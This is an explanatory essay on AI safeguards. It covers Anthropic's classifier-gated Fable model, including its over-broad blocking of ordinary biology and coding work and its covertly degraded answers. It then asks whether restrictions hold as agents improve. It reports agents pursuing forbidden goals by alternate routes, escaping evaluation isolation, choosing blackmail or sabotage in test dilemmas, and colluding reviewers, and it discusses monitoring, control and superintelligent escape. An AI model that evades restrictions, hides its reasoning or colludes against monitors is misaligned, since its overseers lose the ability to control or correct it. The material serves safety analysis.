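The customers don't rely on the judge alone. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands outright, including the one that deletes a folder and its contents. One engineer there left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests when he returned. At Garner Health, the head of platform engineering has configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. The Gusto engineer who works on live infrastructure checks each of those actions by hand, and Anthropic likewise recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. People who keep approval prompts only for such work have far fewer to answer, but none of these studies measured whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

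## Claude Fable 5: one model with and without safeguards

The judge in Claude Code's auto mode looks for actions that the user never authorised. The safeguards around Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, mainly address people who deliberately ask for something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Because they filter for dangerous subjects, they do little to prevent the model's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal.

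Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it. Both have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a difference between their scores comes from the protective layer.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had judged a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, could use it. The same group got Mythos 5 in June, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

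### What happens to a blocked request

Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and Fable's output. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. When a classifier detects one of these subjects, it stops Fable from responding. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at launch, answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch.

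This fallback makes a false block much less harmful to the user. Suppose an answer from Fable is worth 10 to the user and one from Opus is worth 8. The user loses 10 from a mistaken refusal but only 2 from a mistaken fallback, so a developer can accept five times as many mistaken fallbacks for the same total loss.

When a block is correct, falling back to Opus likewise prevents only the harm that Fable could do and Opus could not, so Opus must be too weak or too well guarded to do serious damage itself. The arrangement worked as intended on cybersecurity tests. According to the system card, Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), while Fable performed about as well as Opus.

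Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one block can disrupt more than one answer. After that switch, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger another block.

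Fable's API returns a refusal for blocked requests by default, and programmers have to set up the fallback themselves. Without the fallback, a false block can halt an automated job.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, the method behind these filters. Developers write a constitution, a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. A language model then generates many examples of both kinds, and the developers train the filters on them. They can cover a new danger by revising the constitution and generating new examples.

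One classifier in the 2025 system checked the user's request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. Together they raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

A version from January 2026 greatly reduced both drawbacks. It also added a classifier that reads the whole exchange, because checking requests and answers separately can miss an answer that looks harmless until it is read alongside the question. Running this classifier on everything would take a lot of compute.

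The developers therefore arranged the checks in a cascade. As the model processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations. A probe, a very simple classifier, uses these numbers to estimate whether an exchange is dangerous. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated the activations. Only exchanges that the probe finds suspicious go on to the fuller check.

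If the probe adds *p* to the model's computing, the fuller check adds *k*, and the probe flags a share *f* of exchanges, the average overhead is *p* + *fk*. For example, if *p* is 0.1%, *k* is 25%, and *f* is 2%, the average overhead is 0.1% + 0.02 × 25%, or 0.6%. The fuller check can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, as with the fast filter in auto mode.

The 2026 system refused 0.05% of queries in production. Anthropic says Fable's classifiers extend its earlier ones and have wider coverage.

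### Five percent of what?

At Fable's launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, which is a share of queries rather than sessions.

If each query has a 0.05% chance of triggering a block, the chance of at least one block is 0.5% in a session of 10 queries and 4.9% in a session of 100. These estimates are rough because real blocks cluster around certain subjects, but they show that a per-query block rate can't be compared with a per-session rate without knowing how long sessions are.

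Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons, whereas Fable's blocked most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity. The 0.05% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Fable's classifiers blocked questions.

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 then apologizes*, a summary of press coverage, cites a report that the filters blocked about 9% of all requests. That number probably comes from a benchmark. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a review of independent tests, gives 9% as the share of questions Fable refused on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

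| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.38 percentage points | Extra refusals in ordinary traffic with the 2025 classifiers |
| 0.05% | Production queries refused by the January 2026 classifiers |
| Under 5% | Sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards triggered, at launch |
| 0.03% | Traffic affected by Fable 5's restrictions on AI development alone |
| About 8% | Fallbacks on the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index |
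| About 9% | Questions Fable 5 refused on Humanity's Last Exam |

These figures count correct blocks along with mistaken ones, so none of them is a false-block rate. They are also averages, so they don't show how unevenly the blocks are spread across users. If 4% of sessions involve biology or security research and the classifiers interrupt all of them, the average is 4%, even though those researchers can't use Fable for their work and nobody else is interrupted.

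### The first week

Complaints began almost at once. According to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online and got an answer from Opus instead of Fable. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, described customers whose harmless questions Fable refused to answer. The Verge found that Fable refused basic biology questions, and TechCrunch reported complaints from security researchers that the restrictions were too strict for legitimate work. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

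Independent testers found that the safeguards reduced Fable's usefulness much more in some subjects than in others. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, scored Fable both with Opus answering the blocked questions and with those questions counted as failures.

| Test | Opus answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a broad set of economically useful tasks | 75.14% | 74.92% |
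| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the broad test, blocks hardly affected the score. On GPQA Diamond, the scores differ by nearly 38 percentage points, so the classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the questions. Opus answered most of the blocked questions correctly, which kept the combined score high. For exam questions like these, falling back to Opus preserved much of the usefulness that refusals would have lost.

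The fallback to Opus was less successful on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on extended projects, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. When the safeguards diverted part or all of a task to Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%. The diverted tasks were often scientific and may have been harder, which could explain some of the difference. The evaluators reported that the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, but the overall pass rate of 22.0% implies an intervention rate of only about 15%, so the reported figures may describe different sets of tasks.

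Outside evaluators couldn't compare Fable with Mythos directly in these tests because they had no access to Mythos 5. Anthropic also keeps all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. Because of this, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to submit its secret questions.

### The safeguards users couldn't see

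At launch, Fable also had restrictions on helping people develop frontier AI models, the most advanced ones. If someone asked for help with, say, the infrastructure for training a large model, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful and didn't tell the user. Two of the methods, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, were changing the query and steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it writes.

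Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. Protests began within hours, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called losing access in an underhand way "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy made it more believable that companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research, so the technology would advance anyway while power became more concentrated.

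Anthropic introduced the restriction because other developers might use Fable to build equally dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives. Anthropic had estimated that this one would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

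The argument about probing is sound, since someone who sees each block can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. But secrecy also hides the safeguard's mistakes. Users can report a visible fallback or try another model, but if they get a deliberately poor answer, they may spend days looking for the fault in their own work. A low estimated rate is less reassuring when the people affected can't tell, and Anthropic would receive fewer of the reports it needs to reduce false blocks.

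Within two days, Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like the others. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category. Lambert praised the quick response in an update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

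### July: more blocks on ordinary coding

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a stricter cybersecurity classifier.

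According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier stopped the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so false positives now affected ordinary programmers as well as security specialists.

Anthropic had already set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers are less likely to miss a dangerous one. The margin was much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic later published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

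| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a client's defences by attacking them | Block until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
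| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, though the safety margin causes some false blocks |

"Dual use" means both attackers and defenders can benefit. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, may send the same request as a criminal.

Suppose 20 of 100,000 requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier misses 4 of them and blocks 300 harmless requests. With a wide margin, it misses 1 and blocks 3,000. The wide margin therefore stops 3 more harmful requests but blocks 2,700 more harmless ones, or 900 for each harmful request stopped. That may be worthwhile if a single harmful request could contribute to a catastrophe and Opus still answers the harmless requests that were blocked, but not if the harmful requests would have achieved little.

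By Anthropic's account, the July change looks closer to the second case. The company found that weaker models could produce everything in Amazon's report, and it classified the work as routine and defensive. The stricter classifier therefore probably prevented little direct harm. Its main benefit was that Fable became available again, which mattered to every user, including those who now encountered more false blocks.

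### August: most biology questions allowed

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it replaced the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals with more of their clinical work.

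To make the change, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier on new examples, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful material and dual-use research. If that protection is largely intact, the 85% cut means that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, but Anthropic didn't publish a miss rate for either version alongside the announcement.

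By then, the old restrictions had become a running joke, and some users had reported sessions that stopped mid-task, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

Fable still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. A more capable model might do the most good in these same fields. At launch, the company reported that Mythos 5 had helped its own protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster.

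Better wording in the constitution can't fully solve this problem, because harmful and beneficial research can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. When a weapons developer and a vaccine researcher send the same request, no classifier can distinguish them based on the request alone.

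As Ray's work on enforcement describes, a gate can reduce both kinds of error only if it gets better information. Here the missing information is who is asking and why. Anthropic tries to get it through verification programmes, which check organisations before giving them a model with fewer restrictions. An approved laboratory can then do work that the public version blocks, without Anthropic loosening the safeguards for everyone. The drawbacks are that users must apply, which may be easier for an established institute than for an independent researcher, and that an approved user might misuse the model or let someone else use it.

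### Fable 5.2 in November

Anthropic has continued to release the model in two forms. It gave Fable 5.1, released in September, a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity. Its improved safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, whose safeguards treat requests as follows:

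| Subject | What Fable 5.2 does |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8. Fable can help with routine security work, but Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and drug design | Falls back to Opus 5 for a large fraction of requests |
| A narrow set of frontier AI development tasks | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocks the request with no fallback |

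Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores with and without safeguards on one test of scientific research by agents. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, which has the safeguards, scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, so Fable kept about 96% of Mythos's lead over it. This is good evidence that strong safeguards can leave most of a model's scientific ability intact, but a single benchmark provides little evidence about the fields the classifiers are meant to block.

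For those fields, the page compares Mythos with a version of Opus 5.5 that has no safeguards. Mythos scored 76.3% to Opus's 67.6% on one cybersecurity test, and 85.1% to 82.6% on designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. Because the gap in protein design is small, falling back to Opus for a dangerous request in that field would offer little protection unless Opus had effective safeguards too. Anthropic runs separate safeguards on its Opus models, so some requests fail there as well.

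Users can also have to pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. To discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that the classifiers block before Fable has written anything, including requests about biology. It chose the categories where it considers false positives least common. It does not charge for requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage.

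### Was it right to release Fable early?

Anthropic chose to launch with classifiers that it knew were too broad. It estimates that waiting for better ones would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Mowshowitz defends the decision by pointing out that without Fable, users would have had Opus all the time, not an unrestricted Mythos. A user who falls back to Opus in 5% of sessions is still better off than one who uses it in every session.

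Suppose people hold 10,000 sessions a week, and Anthropic needs eight weeks to cut the share of sessions with a fallback from 5% to 1%. If it releases Fable immediately, at least 76,000 of the 80,000 sessions in that time run without interruption, whereas none would use Fable if it waited. Waiting also gives users no later advantage, because Anthropic can improve the classifiers just as well after the launch, and the August update suggests that it does.

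This argument is strong if the broad classifiers stop dangerous requests at least as well as the later, more precise ones. The early evidence was encouraging. Anthropic reported that outside participants in a reward programme had spent more than 1,000 hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a way to unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one after only brief testing. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

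Biologists and security researchers got little or nothing from the early release in their own fields, so the average benefit doesn't resolve their complaint. They still had Opus, so they hadn't lost anything. But they could reasonably object that Anthropic advertised the model's scientific ability while withholding it from most scientists, and that a wider programme for approved users wasn't ready at launch. Blocking defenders can also reduce safety, because a security team that can't use the best model may leave flaws in place that an attacker later finds by other means.

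Mowshowitz's comparison holds only when the fallback is visible. A blocked user then gets an answer at least as good as Opus would have given before Fable existed. Under the hidden restrictions on AI development, Fable could give a deliberately weakened answer that was worse than Opus's normal one, and the user had no reason to switch. Mowshowitz, who otherwise defended the launch, called the hidden restrictions a serious mistake.

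## Whether restrictions still work around more capable systems

Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1, but a developer can't keep doing this for each stronger model without eventually blocking most of what users want. It therefore matters how well restrictions keep working as the systems inside them improve.

Whether restrictions still work depends largely on how the harm comes about. A more capable agent will make fewer mistakes like confusing two folders, and an agent making such a mistake isn't looking for a gap in its restrictions. But if a more capable agent keeps trying to finish a task after being blocked, it will be better at finding another way through. A misaligned system, with goals of its own, could look for gaps on purpose.

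### Banning one option at a time

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage bill, and the agent scores each option by how much money it saves. The company also cares about its backups, but the score doesn't account for them.

| Option | Saving per month | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | $900 | No way to recover lost data |
| Make each backup expire after an hour | $880 | Almost no way to recover lost data |
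| Overwrite the backups with empty files | $850 | No way to recover lost data, and harder to notice |
| Compress old log files | $300 | None |

With no rules, the agent deletes the backups. If the company bans that, the agent sets them to expire after an hour, which saves only $20 less. If the company bans that too, the agent overwrites them. It compresses the logs only after a third ban. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. When a rule removes the best-scoring option, a system that searches well picks the next best, which is often very similar and just as harmful.

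A ban can also pass every test and then fail after an upgrade. A weaker agent might think of only two of these options, deleting the backups and compressing the logs. One ban is enough for that agent, but a stronger agent under the same ban finds the hour-long expiry.

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a war-game tournament with fleets designed with the help of his program Eurisko. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships at the rear as fuel carriers, and let damaged ships trade places with them. Eurisko suggested using warships as the fuel carriers, so fresh warships could replace damaged ones. The organisers slowed the exchange for 1982. By Lenat's account, that year's changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one that rewarded a fleet for sinking its own damaged ships, which would otherwise have made it less agile.

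The argument assumes that the system chooses actions by their results, so whatever made the banned option attractive makes similar options attractive too. It also assumes that the system's goal omits something people care about, and that the environment offers too many similar options to list.

That last assumption fails in a small, completely described environment. The shield for the water tank covers all 602 states, so no option is left uncovered unless the model is wrong. In a larger environment, a rule about the outcome can replace a list of forbidden methods. Storage software that rejects any change that would leave less than 30 days of working backups stops all three harmful options, provided it can test whether a backup works. Another solution is to list permitted actions instead of forbidden ones. An agent permitted only to compress logs can't touch the backups, but it also can't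 use harmless ways to save money that aren't on the list.

Agents built on language models only partly fit the assumption about results. They don't score every option and pick the highest, and a block often redirects them well, as it did in the three cases from Anthropic's offices. But in the test by Ji and colleagues, the agent that couldn't find the delete command edited a list of stored files instead, much as the argument predicts.

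In *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.2 on 900 high-risk tasks, each with a restriction it was supposed to obey. The agent continued towards the forbidden goal in 63% of them. Adding publicly available safety skills, which are packages of instructions for agents, reduced this only to 58%, and a system that chooses skills automatically reduced it only to 59%. The agent often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another route. The researchers wrote many of the tasks to trick the agent, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. Skills also depend on the agent's cooperation much more than gates do, so the result is stronger evidence against extra advice than against enforced limits.

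In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), Bruce Schneier argues that nobody can list every restriction and that a creative AI will find the ones people forgot. If you ask a friend for coffee, you don't have to rule out a coffee plantation or a cup taken from a stranger's hands. Writing in June, he gave the example of an AI that gets around a block on a database, but added that as far as anyone knew, this hadn't happened yet. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation got past the isolation meant to contain them, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* notes. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had sometimes worked around a restriction, with minimal real-world impact.

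These reports support Schneier's warning, but he goes too far when he describes constraints as just obstacles to an AI model. How a model responds to a constraint also depends on its training.

### Learning the point of a rule

A cleaning robot in a hurry breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. The next day it breaks a blue one. The owner could keep adding colours to the rule, or hope that after a few corrections the robot learns that it shouldn't break any vases.

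This is a reasonable reply to the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Even the first rule requires some generalisation, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room or light. A model that understood why a rule forbids destructive git commands would also hesitate before deleting a live database.

However, the reply depends on the robot treating a correction as evidence of what its owner wants. If its goal is still only to clean quickly, it has no reason to extend the rule about white vases to blue ones. The corrections must also lead the robot to the right lesson. If the owner complains only about breakages she sees, the robot might learn to break vases when she is out.

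*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models trained on identical examples of good behaviour could adopt different values. Which values they adopted depended on the principles described in documents they had been trained on first.

A model can learn the general point behind a correction better when its training includes the reasons as well as the correct actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. It used those means 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

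### Options that nobody foresees or recognises

A rule about outcomes still requires someone to know which outcomes to forbid. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what happens when an AI system becomes much more capable than the people restricting it. He is mainly concerned with rogue behaviour, in which a system seeks power people don't want it to have.

People can stop a dangerous plan by blocking it in advance or by noticing it while the system carries it out. A highly capable system might find a plan that people could neither anticipate nor recognise as dangerous, in which case neither kind of restriction would work. Carlsmith considers this the main reason to doubt that people could confine a superintelligence, a system far better than people at every mental task.

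Reviewers who can recognise a bad action may still not have time to check every action. Suppose they check one in ten, chosen at random. If a harmful plan takes 50 actions, any of which would reveal it, the chance that they check none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a plan of three actions the chance is 73%, and for a single command, like the one that deleted PocketOS's volume, it is 90%. Checking late doesn't help much either, since that deletion took nine seconds.

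AI reviewers are faster and cheaper than people, so Carlsmith expects that enough computing power could solve much of this. It is harder to find a reviewer capable enough to recognise a superhuman plan and trustworthy enough to report it. A second copy of the same system might cooperate with the first. Developers can insert fake bad actions to test whether the reviewer reports them, but a very capable reviewer might recognise the fakes and report only those.

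Developers can also attack their own restrictions before relying on them. If an escape would take five steps, testers can try each step separately, so that no single success allows an actual escape. Such tests are good for finding weaknesses, but a failed attack shows only that those testers didn't find one, and a more capable system might.

Carlsmith still recommends restricting AI systems as far as possible, while also trying to give them safe motives. Restrictions are most promising around early systems, because people can still recognise most of those systems' plans. Such systems might be too weak to defeat the restrictions but capable enough to help with safety research that could make the next generation safer. Imperfect restrictions can also be useful, because a system with its own goals has to weigh going rogue against cooperating, and cooperation becomes more attractive when going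 rogue is less likely to succeed.

But he thinks this reliance on restrictions should be temporary. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, developers would need a mature science of shaping AI systems' motivations, because restricting a superintelligence safely would probably require help from other superhuman systems that people can trust.

Carlsmith's argument is weaker for naive mistakes, because most of them are easy to recognise. Any database engineer would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. When the judges in earlier cases missed something, they usually lacked a fact, such as who owned a computing job, rather than the intelligence to understand it. Mistakes could become harder to recognise as agents take on work that people can't follow. An honest error in a design too complex for any engineer to check would be about as hard to catch as a deliberate plot.

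### Stacking imperfect layers

A sceptic can describe a loophole in any rule, and another in any rule that closes the first. That would make rules hopeless only if each new loophole were about as easy to use as the last.

Suppose a system needs ability *X* to do serious harm without restrictions, and a higher ability *Y* to do it despite them. A system between *X* and *Y* can't do that harm while restricted, even though a loophole exists. Each restriction that makes the remaining loopholes harder to use raises *Y*. For example, a purchasing agent might be limited to one day, a $10,000 budget and a list of approved vendors. These limits rule out a huge number of harmful plans but hardly affect an ordinary order.

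This is a good argument for restricting early systems, since *Y* doesn't have to be out of reach forever, but it doesn't establish how long the protection lasts. One release could be below *Y* and the next above it, and the developers might not know where *Y* is. Short deadlines and small budgets also don't suit large projects that take months.

The benefit of each extra layer depends on whether it fails on the same actions as the others. In Anthropic's test of overeager actions, auto mode's judge missed 17% of dangerous actions. If a second layer missed 10% and its failures were independent of the judge's, 1.7% (0.17 × 0.10) would get past both. If the second layer missed only actions that the judge also missed, 10% would get past both, and the judge would add nothing to the second layer's protection.

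Real layers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 5% of dangerous actions look so harmless that they get past every layer, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. Of the remaining 95 percentage points, the judge misses 12 and the second layer misses 5. Together they miss 5% + 95% × (12/95) × (5/95), or about 5.6%.

| Layers | Miss rate if failures are independent | Miss rate if 5% of actions get past every layer | Miss rate if failures coincide |
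|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that misses 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Judge and a layer that misses 10% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 10% |
| Judge and two layers that each miss 10% | 0.17% | 5.03% | 10% |

In the middle column, the third layer barely lowers the miss rate, and adding more layers like it cannot bring the rate below 5%. A developer who assumed that the layers fail independently would expect a miss rate of 0.17%, which is too low by a factor of about 30.

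In Anthropic's comparison of human testers with its judge, the testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands and the judge allowed 116. If their failures had been independent, about 100 commands would have passed both. In fact 110 did, so the overlap was only slightly worse than chance. The human layer added little mainly because it caught so few commands.

Layers of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. A false claim of an administrator's approval can mislead two judges in the same way, but it has no effect on a spending cap or a read-only account. Adding such a limit to a judge is therefore usually better than adding a second judge built on the same model.

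More layers also block more harmless actions. If each of five layers independently stops 3% of harmless actions, together they stop 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. A stack that seems excellent at stopping dangerous actions can therefore still make the agent tiresome to use.

A harmful attempt is more likely to get through if the agent keeps trying. Suppose two layers together miss 1.7% of harmful attempts, and the agent tries a different harmful route after each block. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one gets through is 5% after three attempts and 29% after twenty. A rule that stops the agent after a few blocks can therefore reduce the risk as much as adding another layer. Auto mode, for example, returns to the user after three blocks in a row. A more capable agent might need fewer attempts, because it can learn from each block what the layers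 detect.

### Safe but useless

Enough restrictions can make almost anything safe. The clearest example of a perfectly safe agent, according to Arbital's *Safe but useless*, is a rock.

Arbital compares the problem to a pair of scissors. Blades that can cut paper can also do some damage to a person, and wrapping them in foam rubber stops them from cutting paper. The AI equivalent of the wrapped scissors is a powerful system whose only output is a signal that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. A separate program checks the proof before the signal goes out. The system could withhold the signal when a proof exists, but people could trust any signal they received, and a single yes-or-no answer leaves very little room for manipulation. Arbital objects that nobody knows how to do enough good with such answers.

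That is a serious objection if the purpose is to protect the whole world from dangerous AI, as in Arbital's discussion, but it is much weaker for ordinary products. Some mathematicians would be delighted with a machine that only reported which theorems are true. Similarly, read-only permissions barely limit an agent whose tasks rarely require changing a record, as Sankar and colleagues found in telecom.

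Strict limits barely reduce a system's usefulness when they block dangerous abilities it doesn't need. An airline assistant, for example, doesn't need to run shell commands. Limits reduce usefulness much more when they block actions that can be either helpful or harmful, such as deleting files. Developers can avoid that loss if they can make the actions reversible, as Railway did.

A restriction can fail as models improve even if no model ever gets around it, because strict limits become more expensive. Suppose a protective layer mistakenly blocks 3% of 1,000 tasks. This costs $300 if an older model's work is worth $10 a task, but $3,000 if a newer model can do work worth $100 a task. Users then have more reason to switch the layer off, and a company that keeps it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

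### What changes as models improve

Better models break fewer rules (GPT-5 broke fewer than GPT-4o on the airline tasks), and the same progress can produce better judges. But people also give better models more work and wider permissions. The expected loss is the number of actions times the chance that an action is harmful, times the gate's miss rate, times the average damage.

The following figures are invented to show how these changes interact.

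| | Older agent | Newer agent, same judge | Newer agent, better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per week | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of actions that are harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Judge's miss rate | 17% | 17% | 5% |
| Harmful actions that get through per week | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Average damage | $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss per week | $170 | $1,700 | $500 |

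The newer agent makes a fifth as many mistakes per action as the older one, but with the same judge its expected loss is ten times as high. The better judge reduces that loss to about three times the older agent's.

Whether this is worse depends on the value of the extra work. Both agents cause an expected loss of 17 cents per action with the same judge, and the better judge reduces the newer agent's to 5 cents. A company that gets ten times as much useful work might accept a larger total loss. But the average loss per action is a poor guide if a single loss could destroy the company.

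Some restrictions don't weaken as the agent improves. Ray's proof that a gate can enforce a daily transfer cap makes no assumption about the agent's intelligence, so the cap holds for any agent whose payments all have to pass through the gate. But a more capable agent is more likely to find something the cap doesn't cover, such as payments to several accounts that belong to the same person, or a bug in the gate's code.

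Restrictions that depend on understanding the agent are more fragile. Developers can look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic is increasingly concerned about losing this source of information. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

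A gate that checks actions is less affected when a model doesn't write down its reasons, because a request to delete a database still has to reach the database software. Auto mode's judge already ignores the agent's explanations. But a monitor that has to distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one has less evidence. Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, proposes monitoring their internal activity directly as part of the solution. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 classifiers also does this.

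Stronger models also let more people do difficult work. Schneier points out that earlier models often needed elaborate software around them to do their most difficult work, whereas Fable can do much of it from a simple request. That software was also a convenient place for an expert to add checks. A beginner who connects a strong model directly to a command line gets much of the power without those checks.

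### Judgement where the rules run out

If nobody can write a rule for every situation, developers could instead train models to act well without one. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, argues that as models' actions become more consequential, models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

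The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance but kept firm safety boundaries, so it wants its models to use judgement within those limits.

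Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on two risks in how models interpret instructions. A model that follows them only literally fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate, which is when they most need its abilities. But if it privately decides what people "really" want, it puts its own judgement in place of theirs. OpenAI says the model should raise the problem and leave the decision to the person. For example, it can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

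An agent that behaved this way would handle the storage bill well without any list of bans. It would compress the logs, mention that backups account for most of the cost, and ask before changing the backups. The new Spec also tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. A model with good judgement could apply this general rule against nearest unblocked strategies to methods that nobody had listed. But a written instruction doesn't guarantee that models will follow it, and according to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

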